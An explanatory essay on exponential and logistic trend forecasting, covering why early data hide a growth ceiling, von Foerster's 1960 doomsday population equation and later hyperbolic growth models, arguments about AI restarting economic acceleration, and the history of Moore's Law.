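# Exponential trend forecasts: Moore's Law, Kurzweil's singularity and the limits to growth

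## What an exponential forecast assumes

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by extending a curve fitted to past data. Arguments about the future of technology mostly rely on exponential extrapolation, in which the data show growth by a roughly constant factor in each equal period and the forecaster assumes that the factor will hold. Moore's Law is the best-known case. Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular interval. Since 1975, people have usually given that interval as two years. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, argues that information technology as a whole improves exponentially. He predicts that by 2045 this will bring a technological singularity, a period in which machine intelligence makes technical change too fast for people to follow. Other forecasters have extended trends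 in computing power, and lately in the measured abilities of AI systems, to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive.

Growth that draws on a finite resource can't stay exponential forever. Critics of exponential forecasts usually point this out, but a forecast also needs a date for when the growth will stop. Partly for mathematical reasons, it is usually very hard to estimate that date from past growth until the stop is quite close.

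### Doubling times and straight lines

Growth is exponential when a quantity N grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dN/dt = rN, with the solution N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

Here t is time, N₀ is the starting value, r is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. The doubling time of N is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years grows to 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and, after ten years, 3,200. Its r is about 0.35 a year, which compounds to 41% growth each year. The quantity increases by 100 in the first two years and by 1,600 in the last two, but it doubles both times.

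On a logarithmic scale, equal vertical distances represent equal factors, so every doubling has the same height and a series that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line. Extending the line takes only a ruler, which explains much of the appeal of exponential forecasts. The scale also makes errors easy to miss, because a 10% error in a data point takes up only about a seventh of the height of one doubling.

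The equation depends on a strong assumption. For infections, *COVID-19 Regional Waves and Spread Risk Assessment* (2022), a study of the epidemic in Guatemala, states it as the assumption that each case contributes as much to further growth no matter how many cases came before. An infected person would then pass the disease on as easily in a town where half the people are immune as in a town where nobody is. For a technology, the equivalent would be that the tenth doubling comes as easily as the first, or that money and effort grow fast enough to make up for the difference.

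### The logistic curve

Pierre François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, dropped that assumption in 1838 when he modelled population growth. His logistic equation adds a brake:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity, and N/K is the fraction of it already reached. While N is tiny the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential at rate r. As N approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth dies away with it. The solution is

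N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)·e^(−rt))

which traces an S: slow, steep, slow again. The curve climbs fastest at its inflection point, at half the ceiling, and it approaches K without ever passing it. Scientists use the model very widely. *Parameter Estimation for Differential Equation Models Using Generalized Profiling* (2026), a tutorial on fitting such equations, lists applications to cells over several hours, polyps on oyster shells over a month and human populations over millennia.

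### Why early data hide the ceiling

Let E be the exponential that a logistic curve follows in its earliest stage, the path the quantity would have kept to if there had been no ceiling. A little algebra turns the solution above into

N = KE / (K + E)

and the shortfall of the logistic curve below its own exponential, as a fraction of that exponential, is then

(E − N)/E = E/(K + E) = N/K

So the curve falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached. It lies 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10%. Few records of social or technical change are good enough to show a 10% gap. Theodore Modis, a physicist who has fitted logistic curves for decades, reports an extreme case in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). When he updated his curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

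This is awkward because little time remains before the inflection point. The ratio of the part reached to the part left, N/(K − N), equals E/K, so it doubles once in every initial doubling time. The ratio is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 1 at the half-way point. This ninefold increase takes log₂(9), or about 3.2, doubling times. With a two-year doubling time, the curve goes from "no visible slowdown" to the inflection point in a little over six years.

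By the same arithmetic, raising the ceiling K tenfold delays every stage of the levelling-off by only log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times, which is less than seven years in the example. The table shows an exponential curve and two logistic curves that initially follow it closely, with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
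| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 126 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 6,210 |

After seven doublings the two logistic curves are about 10% apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other.

All this assumes that the brake tightens a little with every step, as in Verhulst's model. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on S-shaped curves in forecasting, describes a family of curves in which the brake stays off until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart. In principle, three noise-free points determine a true logistic curve. But a forecaster who chooses the logistic form only because it is easy to fit gets what the paper calls "spurious certainty",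 because the ceiling then comes from the choice of formula and not from the data.

Their practical example is the spread of a new product. Early data come from innovators and early adopters, while the inflection point depends on the majority who have not yet bought it. If the majority behave differently, the early sales figures contain no information about them. Their simulations of an epidemic with two sub-populations included pairs of settings that produced matching case numbers for 18 days and sharply diverging numbers after that.

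### How far out a fitted ceiling can be

In the largest attempt to quantify this uncertainty, Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with random noise added. (Modis later gave the number as 40,000.) *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb based on these fits. If the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. In 2007 Modis quoted nearly the same result with 95% confidence, so the exact confidence level is uncertain.

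An error of 20% in a ceiling is small, about a quarter of a doubling, but getting that close requires data covering half the curve. By then the original exponential is at twice the real value, so anyone who trusted it already knows it was wrong. The estimate becomes more precise as the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the cumulative output of American crude oil from traditional extraction, with data covering 85% of the curve, and puts the uncertainty of the ceiling at ±2.8% with 95% confidence. These error bars are also valid only if the process is logistic, which an early forecaster cannot check.

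Estimates of the ceiling are poor before the half-way point. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop at the middle of the curve. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) took a slightly generalised logistic model of an epidemic with a known final size of 20,000 cases, made 500 noisy copies of its data, and fitted the model to longer and longer stretches of each, from the first 20 observations to the first 90. The final size was the least certain of the three quantities they estimated, and observations from before the peak in new cases (the inflection point) did little to narrow it down. With the noisier kinds of data, the uncertainty could even rise as growth began to slow, before dropping sharply once the peak had passed.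 The estimate of the growth rate settled early. Early data therefore help a forecaster estimate the growth rate, r, but the forecast depends on the ceiling, K.

The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and that noise makes this worse. He recommends running several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his own forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later (he replied that this was within the expected error). Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of a ceiling tend towards about twice the current level, and that the inflection point always seems imminent. They advise treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth is strongly limited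 from the start.

They also ran a small simulation, using five noisy points from roughly the first quarter of a curve whose ceiling was 1. Over 500 runs, the average estimate of the ceiling was fairly close, at 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the test was easy, because the method assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Nobody forecasting a new technology starts with that information.

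Some authors are more hopeful about estimating the ceiling early. *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (2014) maintains that a forecaster can do this effectively by finding the moment when growth accelerates most. On a logistic curve this happens at 21.1% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is about 4.7 times the level at that moment. The arithmetic is right, but acceleration is a difference between differences, which magnifies any noise, and the 21.1% holds only if the curve is exactly logistic. In the first months of COVID-19, Tátrai and Várallyay proposed in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) that fits become reliable once the fitted ceiling is less than three times the current count. But this test relies on the fitted ceiling, so a fit can pass because its ceiling is too low, and Sandberg and colleagues report that the ceilings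 in that paper were large underestimates. *Forecasting* (2020), a multi-author survey of the field in which Modis wrote the part on logistic curves, mentions stricter researchers who trust no ceiling estimated before the midpoint. The simulations are closer to their view than to the more hopeful one.

### Why a high R² does not settle it

People often defend a trend by pointing to how well the curve fits, usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. In a series that has grown a hundredfold, nearly all the variation is the growth itself, so almost any curve that rises by about the right amount will have a high R².

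The table's numbers show how weak this test is. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, at each doubling time from zero to seven, has an R² of 0.9998. The data are logistic, but an exponential fits them almost perfectly because a growth rate about 2% too low offsets most of the difference. Seven doubling times later, the fitted exponential has reached roughly 13,600 and the logistic curve 942.

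Statisticians have long known that a close fit does not show which model produced the data. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, simulated pharmacological data and fitted rival models to them. The evidence for the true model was sometimes 500 times stronger than for a rival, yet R² differed only in the third to fifth decimal place. Two other criteria, AICc and BIC, which penalize a model for each extra parameter, did significantly better. They are worth using, but they use only the existing data, and no criterion can distinguish two curves that nearly coincide over the whole record. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam (1998), in a passage that Sandberg and colleagues quote, similarly simulated series from known processes and found that measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide to which model had produced the data.

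### Four ways to be wrong

**The rate changes.** Growth continues, but with a longer or shorter doubling time. In 1859, an article called *Populatory Calculations* projected that the United States would have 110 million people in 1900 if the population kept growing at the rate of the previous fifteen years. The 1890 count in *Census Bulletin, No. 12* was 62,480,540, so the population would have had to grow 76% in the next ten years to reach the forecast. It was still growing, but more slowly, and a modest change in the rate compounds over forty years. If the rate rises instead, the extrapolation comes out too low.

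**The trend ends.** The quantity levels off or declines. In the 2024 study, for example, American oil output from traditional extraction has been on the falling side of its curve since about 1976. Oil from newer methods belongs to a different curve, so a trend may end for one technique but not for the industry that used it.

**The measured quantity stops tracking what people care about.** The forecast can then be correct without answering the question. Karami and colleagues examined several models, including one in which only a fraction of infections are reported. If testing expands, reported cases can keep doubling while actual infections do not. Commercial forecasts have the same weakness. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011) fitted a logistic curve to Facebook's user numbers to judge whether investors were overpaying for the company. A perfect forecast of users would still give a wrong valuation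 if the money earned from each user changed. No statistical test on the series alone will detect this problem, because the series still follows the forecast trend.

**Growth passes a ceiling that the forecaster set.** This is the sceptic's error, and it has a long record. The American biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted one limit after another for human numbers in the twentieth century, and according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* world population went past each of them without a pause. His curves with Lowell Reed for the United States did describe the population up to 1930, as *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* recounts, but growth in the following decades was significantly greater. (Later modellers dropped the ceiling altogether and fitted hyperbolic growth, whose doubling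 time keeps shrinking; that brought troubles of its own.)

The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Many more papers went on to predict an imminent peak, but world output was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that put the final number of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million. By the time of their paper, the count was at least ten times that. In both cases the forecasters had good reason to believe that a limit existed, but they did not know where it was. Fitted curves tend to underestimate the limit, which pushes people towards announcing it too soon.

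### A few more doublings, or no end at all

It is easy to defend a sweeping trend forecast with arguments that support only a modest one. For example, the straight line fitted to the first seven doublings in the table is 35% too high two doubling times beyond the data, and 79% too high three beyond, when the curve is already halfway to its ceiling. Many planners could accept either error for a quantity that has grown a hundredfold, but seven doubling times beyond the data, the line is too high by a factor of fourteen.

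A forecast of when a quantity will cross a threshold is more fragile than a forecast of next year's level, even when both come from the same fit. In this example, the same line reaches 900 after ten doubling times, but the quantity actually takes a little over thirteen. The line reaches 1,000 only slightly later, although the curve never gets there.

Even a short forecast assumes that the conditions behind the past growth will persist for a while. Modis takes these conditions to include every type of event that occurred during the historical record. A rival's new product therefore does not upset a sales forecast if rivals launched such products all along, but a nuclear war would. The assumption is reasonable over two or three doublings when the record covers ten. It becomes less reasonable with each further doubling, because the quantity enters a range where nobody has observed how it behaves.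 In 1889 the journalist S. H. Preston, in *Looking Forward*, extended a century of American population growth by another century and arrived at a billion people. That is only four doublings from the 65 million he started with, and the country has never come near it.

A claim of indefinite growth assumes even more. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion, so forecasting thirty more assumes either that there is no ceiling within that range or that something will keep raising it. One serious argument for the second assumption is that technologies succeed one another. Modis describes cascading S-curves, in which a new curve starts as the last one levels off, so the total can keep rising even though each curve flattens. Whether another technology will be ready in time depends on what engineers have in the laboratory and what physics permits, and the fit of the previous curve is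 not evidence about either.

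## Growth models that reach infinity on a fixed date

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a definite date because its doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas exponential growth stays finite on every date. Forecasters estimate that date by fitting the formula to data. Mathematicians call the point where the formula becomes infinite a singularity, a narrower sense of the word than Kurzweil's. The best-known forecast of this kind predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

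### How feedback produces a date

In exponential growth the rate r stays the same however large the quantity N becomes. Suppose instead that more people produce more technology, and that better technology supports more people. The growth rate then rises with N. In the simplest case it equals N/C, where C is a constant, and

dN/dt = (N/C)·N = N²/C, with the solution N(t) = C/(t₀ − t)

Here t₀ is the date of the singularity. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(t₀ − t), and N doubles whenever the remaining time halves. With 64 years to go, the next doubling takes 32 years, and the ones after it take 16, 8, 4 and so on. These intervals add up to 64 years, so N doubles infinitely many times before t₀. An exponential that started with the same 32-year doubling time would double twice in those 64 years.

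If dN/dt is proportional to N^(1+ε), N reaches infinity on a finite date for any ε above zero, not only for the square (ε = 1). A smaller ε makes that date later. At ε = 0, growth is exponential and N never reaches infinity.

A hyperbola bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, but plotting 1/N against time turns it into a straight line. Since 1/N = (t₀ − t)/C, the line falls to zero at t₀. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate by extending the line with a ruler, as with an exponential on a logarithmic scale.

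### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) argued that the logistic curve suits fruit flies in milk bottles, which compete for the available resources, but not people. People communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. *Doomsday* therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N, as a₀N^(1/k), and estimated a₀ and k from the data.

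They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copies of others. (They left 1958 itself out of the calculation.) A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the simple hyperbola above. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way.

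"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also estimates how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same equation and the population evidence of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors shrank along with the time remaining, so they don't show that the forecast was getting closer to the truth. Each is between a seventh and a quarter of the time then left, as is the paper's own margin of about ten years for 1960. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the universe. The paper reports this result with amusement, and it is a fair warning about using the curve outside its data.

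The table compares the formula with the United Nations' 2024 estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, the doomsday equation's predictions were too low. They were still more accurate than most demographers' forecasts through the 1970s and 1980s, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports the same judgement from the economist Javier Birchenall, who notes that standard projections repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s. SciTechDaily says population fell behind the equation in about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really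 Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. A forecaster who checked the equation against thirty years of new data would have had little reason to drop it, yet by 2020 its prediction was more than three times the actual population.

### How seriously the authors meant it

The fit's margin of five and a half years is too wide to identify a day of the week. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the 13th was also von Foerster's birthday. Time (1960) reported that he did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

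The historian Alan MacEachern, who has gone through von Foerster's papers, relates in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and never broke character in public. An early version of the paper had humanity "choke" to death on the predicted day, which was later changed to "squeezed". When *Science* sent von Foerster a letter it meant to print, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry.

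Despite its joke, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* seriously recommended a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The scientists also took criticism seriously and defended their mathematics. Demographers were annoyed. Two years later, Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The forecast did prove unreliable, but demonstrating this took longer than he expected.

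### Why the pattern broke

One early objection was that population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is true and rules out an infinite population, but the doubling time in the formula is about half the time remaining, so it doesn't fall to nine months until the middle of 2025, when the predicted population is already around 120 billion. The years children take to reach childbearing age set a tighter limit, but population growth was slowing before either limit mattered.

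Instead, people had fewer children. The equation needs a growth rate that keeps rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in the late 1970s, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell. This is why the table shows population growing faster than the formula required at first and more slowly later. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, the reduction von Foerster and his co-authors had asked for.

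More people produced more technology, which in turn produced more people. This feedback broke down when families that could afford more children chose to have fewer. Food and medicine went on improving, but new inventions no longer raised the growth rate of the population. Famine and crowding did not cause the slowdown. Some ecologists nevertheless believe that humanity has exceeded its limits. Bradshaw (2026) and his co-authors estimate that the Earth might be able to sustain at most 2.5 billion people, and argue that it cannot sustain even today's population without a major change in how people use resources. If they are right, the population has already passed the limit, and knowing the limit would not have shown when growth would slow.

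### Yakovenko's re-analysis

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve to a much longer record in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits them all. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and then accelerated slowly. The graph of 1/N did not follow the steep straight line that points to infinity until about 1700, and he puts that singularity in 2030.

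In Yakovenko's fit, the break comes in 1693, when the speed of growth roughly quadruples. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a different statistical method and dates the start of that revolution to about 1700. The break limits how much the past can support a forecast, because if one feedback law had governed all of history, its constant should not have changed by a factor of four within a few decades. On Yakovenko's reading, von Foerster and his students had less than three hundred years of evidence for their curve, rather than the two thousand they believed they had.

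Even within those three centuries, the date is uncertain because changing the exponent can compensate for changing the date. Yakovenko describes earlier work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and got tolerable fits with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?*, a tutorial on the model, suggests trying 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also gives a reasonable fit. Noisy historical estimates can hardly distinguish between these exponents, so the predicted date can range from 2030 to 2100.

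After 2000 the data leave the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces it with

N(t) = C / √((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

where τ, here 32 years, keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Far from t₀ this is the old hyperbola, but near t₀ the curve rounds off into a peak. It gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

The second half of that is open to doubt because the formula is symmetrical, so population has to fall exactly as it rose, and no data on falling world population went into the fit. Popular Science gives the 2026 population as about 8.3 billion, already above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko's World Bank figures run slightly lower than the United Nations'. Bradshaw and his co-authors project a peak of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076, while the United Nations expects about 10 billion in 2100, according to Nautilus. As with the fitted ceiling,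 the forecast beyond the data depends heavily on the choice of formula.

### From population to the economy

Economists have built the same feedback out of more familiar parts. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) begins with a fixed amount of land and a level of technology A. Output is A·N^α, with α below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less. In a Malthusian world, population grows until output per person is down to subsistence, so N^(1−α) is proportional to A. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate gN. Combining the two gives

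dN/dt = g/(1 − α) · N²

which is von Foerster's equation with an economic explanation attached.

Kremer compared his model with population estimates going back a million years and found that, for most of that time, larger populations had grown faster. His more persuasive test used geography. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more technology, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 their technology and population density did rank roughly by size. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, but this evidence does not depend on guesses about world population in the Stone Age. Kremer's model also allows fertility to fall once people are rich enough,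 so it is consistent with the slowdown in population growth in the late twentieth century.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product, instead of population, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures, and in the median case output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that an economy with this feedback is unstable and that something outside the model must eventually intervene. But world economic growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. In the model, this can only be bad luck, although those decades look very much like the period when the population feedback failed.

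In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked how an approaching singularity would show up in economic statistics. Computing may improve explosively, but if the economy also needs things that improve slowly, those come to dominate costs and hold back total growth. Growth explodes only if people can substitute the fast-improving inputs for the slow ones. In that case, consumers should spend a rising share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Capital, which includes computers and software, should take a rising share of national income, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster.

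Most of his tests came out negative. Spending did not shift towards the goods with the fastest-falling prices, and productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that an extrapolation put the singularity around a century away. That estimate is also a trend extrapolation and deserves the same caution. His data predate the current generation of AI systems, so they show that computing had not set off a growth explosion by then, but they don't test whether machines that do research would.

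### Could AI restore the feedback?

In 2019 the American essayist Scott Alexander argued that AI might restart the acceleration of economic growth, crediting most of the good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On his account, growth accelerated for millennia because wealth fed more people and some of those people made discoveries. The acceleration ended around 1960, when greater wealth stopped leading to more people. Machines had taken over much human labour by then, but they did not make discoveries. With AI, money could buy computers that do research. These systems would not need to be much cleverer than people, as long as a richer world could run more of them.

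Unlike most extrapolations, the argument includes a reason why the old trend stopped and a specific change that could restart it. But its historical half is shaky. Alexander himself warned that it depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and ignoring many outliers, and Yakovenko's break at 1693 is evidence against a single smooth acceleration.

The forward-looking half depends on how hard new discoveries become. Suppose that output is proportional to technology A, and that society spends a fixed share of it on AI researchers. Their number is then proportional to A. If each researcher's rate of discovery changes with the state of technology as A^φ,

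dA/dt is proportional to A · A^φ = A^(1+φ)

Growth is hyperbolic if φ is above zero, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier. It is exponential if φ is zero, and slower than exponential if φ is below zero, because the easy discoveries have gone and each new one takes more work. Alexander acknowledged this last effect in human research, where a growing share of the population has gone into science without speeding up growth. Cheaper computing would help, since the same money would buy more AI researchers each year. So the restored link between money and researchers does not guarantee a singularity, and evidence that AI speeds up AI research would not establish the value of φ for the rest of the economy.

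Nordhaus's point about slow inputs also applies here. A laboratory that can hire a million AI researchers still has to wait for a clinical trial to finish or a factory to be built, and these delays could limit growth as pregnancy does in the population model. Alexander expected such a bottleneck eventually, but thought that things could become very strange before it slowed growth. That is possible, because the nine-month limit in that model would have allowed 120 billion people.

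## What Moore predicted and what produced the doubling

Moore's 1965 forecast covered only ten years and began with an argument about cost. The magazine *Electronics* had asked Moore, then director of research at the Californian chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next decade of his industry. An integrated circuit, which puts transistors and other components on a single piece of silicon, still cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and the main buyer was the military. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that he mainly wanted to tell readers that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics.

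### The cheapest number of components

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argues that the cost per component depends on two opposing effects. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package however many components it has, so each extra component lowers the cost per component. But the more components a chip has, the more likely it is that one of them fails. This lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, and so spreads the cost of the failed chips over fewer working ones.

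A simple model (not Moore's own) shows how these effects produce a minimum. Suppose that a chip costs c to make, and that a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/m), where m is larger the better the factory. Each component on a working chip then costs

c·e^(n/m) / n

which is lowest when n = m. If engineers double m, the cheapest chip has twice as many components and each costs half as much. Moore put the minimum at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and expected 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. (The model would make it a twentieth, because it keeps the cost of a chip fixed.)

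He then plotted actual chips. The series started with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with a circuit of about 60 components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but had not yet sold. That is about six doublings in six years. Ten more years at the same rate gave about 60,000 components in 1975. The figure in the article is 65,000, which is about 2 to the power of 16. According to the Computer History Museum, he drew the line through just five points in an earlier internal version of the paper.

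Extending six doublings by another ten was bold, and Moore later said that he had simply continued the line and did not expect much precision. But he also considered in the article whether such a chip could be built, and his forecast did not depend on a new invention. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were already an inch or more across. Moore also saw no fundamental obstacle to better yields, which he thought needed only engineering effort.

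### How the forecast turned out

By 1975 Moore had left Fairchild for Intel, and at a conference that year he compared the forecast with the most complex chips of the previous decade. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year. His latest example was a memory chip storing 16,384 bits in a charge-coupled device (CCD), which holds and moves data as small packets of electric charge. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, counts it as 32,000 components. Growth from 60 components to 32,000 is roughly 500-fold, or nine doublings instead of the ten forecast, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two.

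How accurate the forecast looks depends heavily on which chip is used to test it. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), a critical history of the forecast, Ilkka Tuomi points out that Intel stopped making the CCD memory after a few months. Intel's 8080 microprocessor of the same period had only 4,500 transistors, and by that measure the forecast was too high by a factor of thirteen. But Tuomi also mentions an Intel chip of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) with 16,384 transistors and about as many capacitors, or about 33,000 components in total, so the result does not depend on the failed CCD.

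Moore's graph also has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Mollick (2006), who interviewed Moore for a history of the law, explains that he left them out because none had close to as many components as factories could have managed. Designers had not yet found products that needed so many. The graph therefore shows the most components that manufacturers could put on a chip. That was reasonable for Moore's purpose, but ordinary chips did not double every year.

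### Splitting the trend into its parts

In 1975 Moore examined what had produced the growth since 1959, rather than just extending the line on the graph, which was still straight. The area of the most complex chips had increased 20-fold. Lines and the gaps between them had narrowed from about 25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which he estimated had raised density 32-fold. Together these factors explain a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling meant about 65,000-fold. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly ways of using less of the chip for insulation and wiring between components.

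| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer design | 100 | 6.6 |
| Together | 64,000 | 16.0 |

The factors multiply, so their doublings add up, and cleverness accounts for about 42% of the total. Tuomi puts its share at two-thirds, but these figures do not give that result. Tuomi also objects that Moore used about 64,000 components in his calculation, when his newest chip had half that many. The objection is fair, but correcting the number only reduces the factor for cleverness from 100 to 50. The other two factors, on which the new forecast depended, stay the same.

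Moore then considered how long each source could last. Increasing chip area depended on reducing defects in the silicon, and he saw no fundamental limit to that. He expected no basic problems with finer lines until they were at least five times finer. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, or two doublings, because the working parts of a CCD already lie side by side with no contacts between them, which left hardly any wasted space to remove.

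Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings in 16 years remain, which is one every 21 months. Moore rounded this to a doubling every two years.

Moore got the date of the change wrong because, as he wrote in 2006, "I knew too much." He knew that Intel had a CCD memory four times larger almost ready and another, larger still, in development, so he expected annual doubling to continue for some years and the new rate to arrive by the end of the decade. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from chip packaging could wipe out stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and the larger memories never went on sale. The slowdown came at once. The error mattered because five years of annual doubling give nearly six times as many components as five years at the slower rate.

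The method was still far more accurate than the straight line. Starting from 32,000 components in 1975, doubling every year would have given 34 billion by 1995, and doubling every two years would have given 33 million. Adding the parts without rounding gives about 100 million. The leading memory chip that Moore expected on the market in 1995 or 1996 stored 64 megabits, which takes about 67 million transistors, or about 134 million components if capacitors are included. He said he should have trusted his own calculation and drawn the steeper line from 1975.

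This is the model case for forecasting a trend from its parts, because Moore predicted a slowdown that was not yet visible in the total. A forecaster can study what drives each part and what would stop it, which is hard to do from the total alone. But the remaining parts were also exponential trends, and Moore had to assume that they would continue. In 1995 he found that lines had kept getting finer at almost exactly the old rate, while chip area had grown a little more slowly than before. If either trend had not continued, his new doubling time would have been wrong. Moore knew from Intel's laboratory that the gains from cleverness would run out, but products he saw there misled him about when.

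### Where the 18 months came from

Moore (2003) said in *Keynote Transcript*, a lecture to chip designers, that he had put the doubling time at one year and then at two, never at the 18 months many people associate with Moore's Law. He attributed that figure to an Intel colleague, David House, who was talking about processor performance. Performance grew faster than the number of components because the chips also ran at higher speeds.

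Tuomi doubts this origin because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second) were rising slowly. But by his own figures, clock speed grew about fourfold in ten years. Multiplying that growth by a two-year doubling of components gives a combined doubling time of 17 months, so House could have arrived at the number this way. Mollick found no author who could trace the 18-month figure to its original source.

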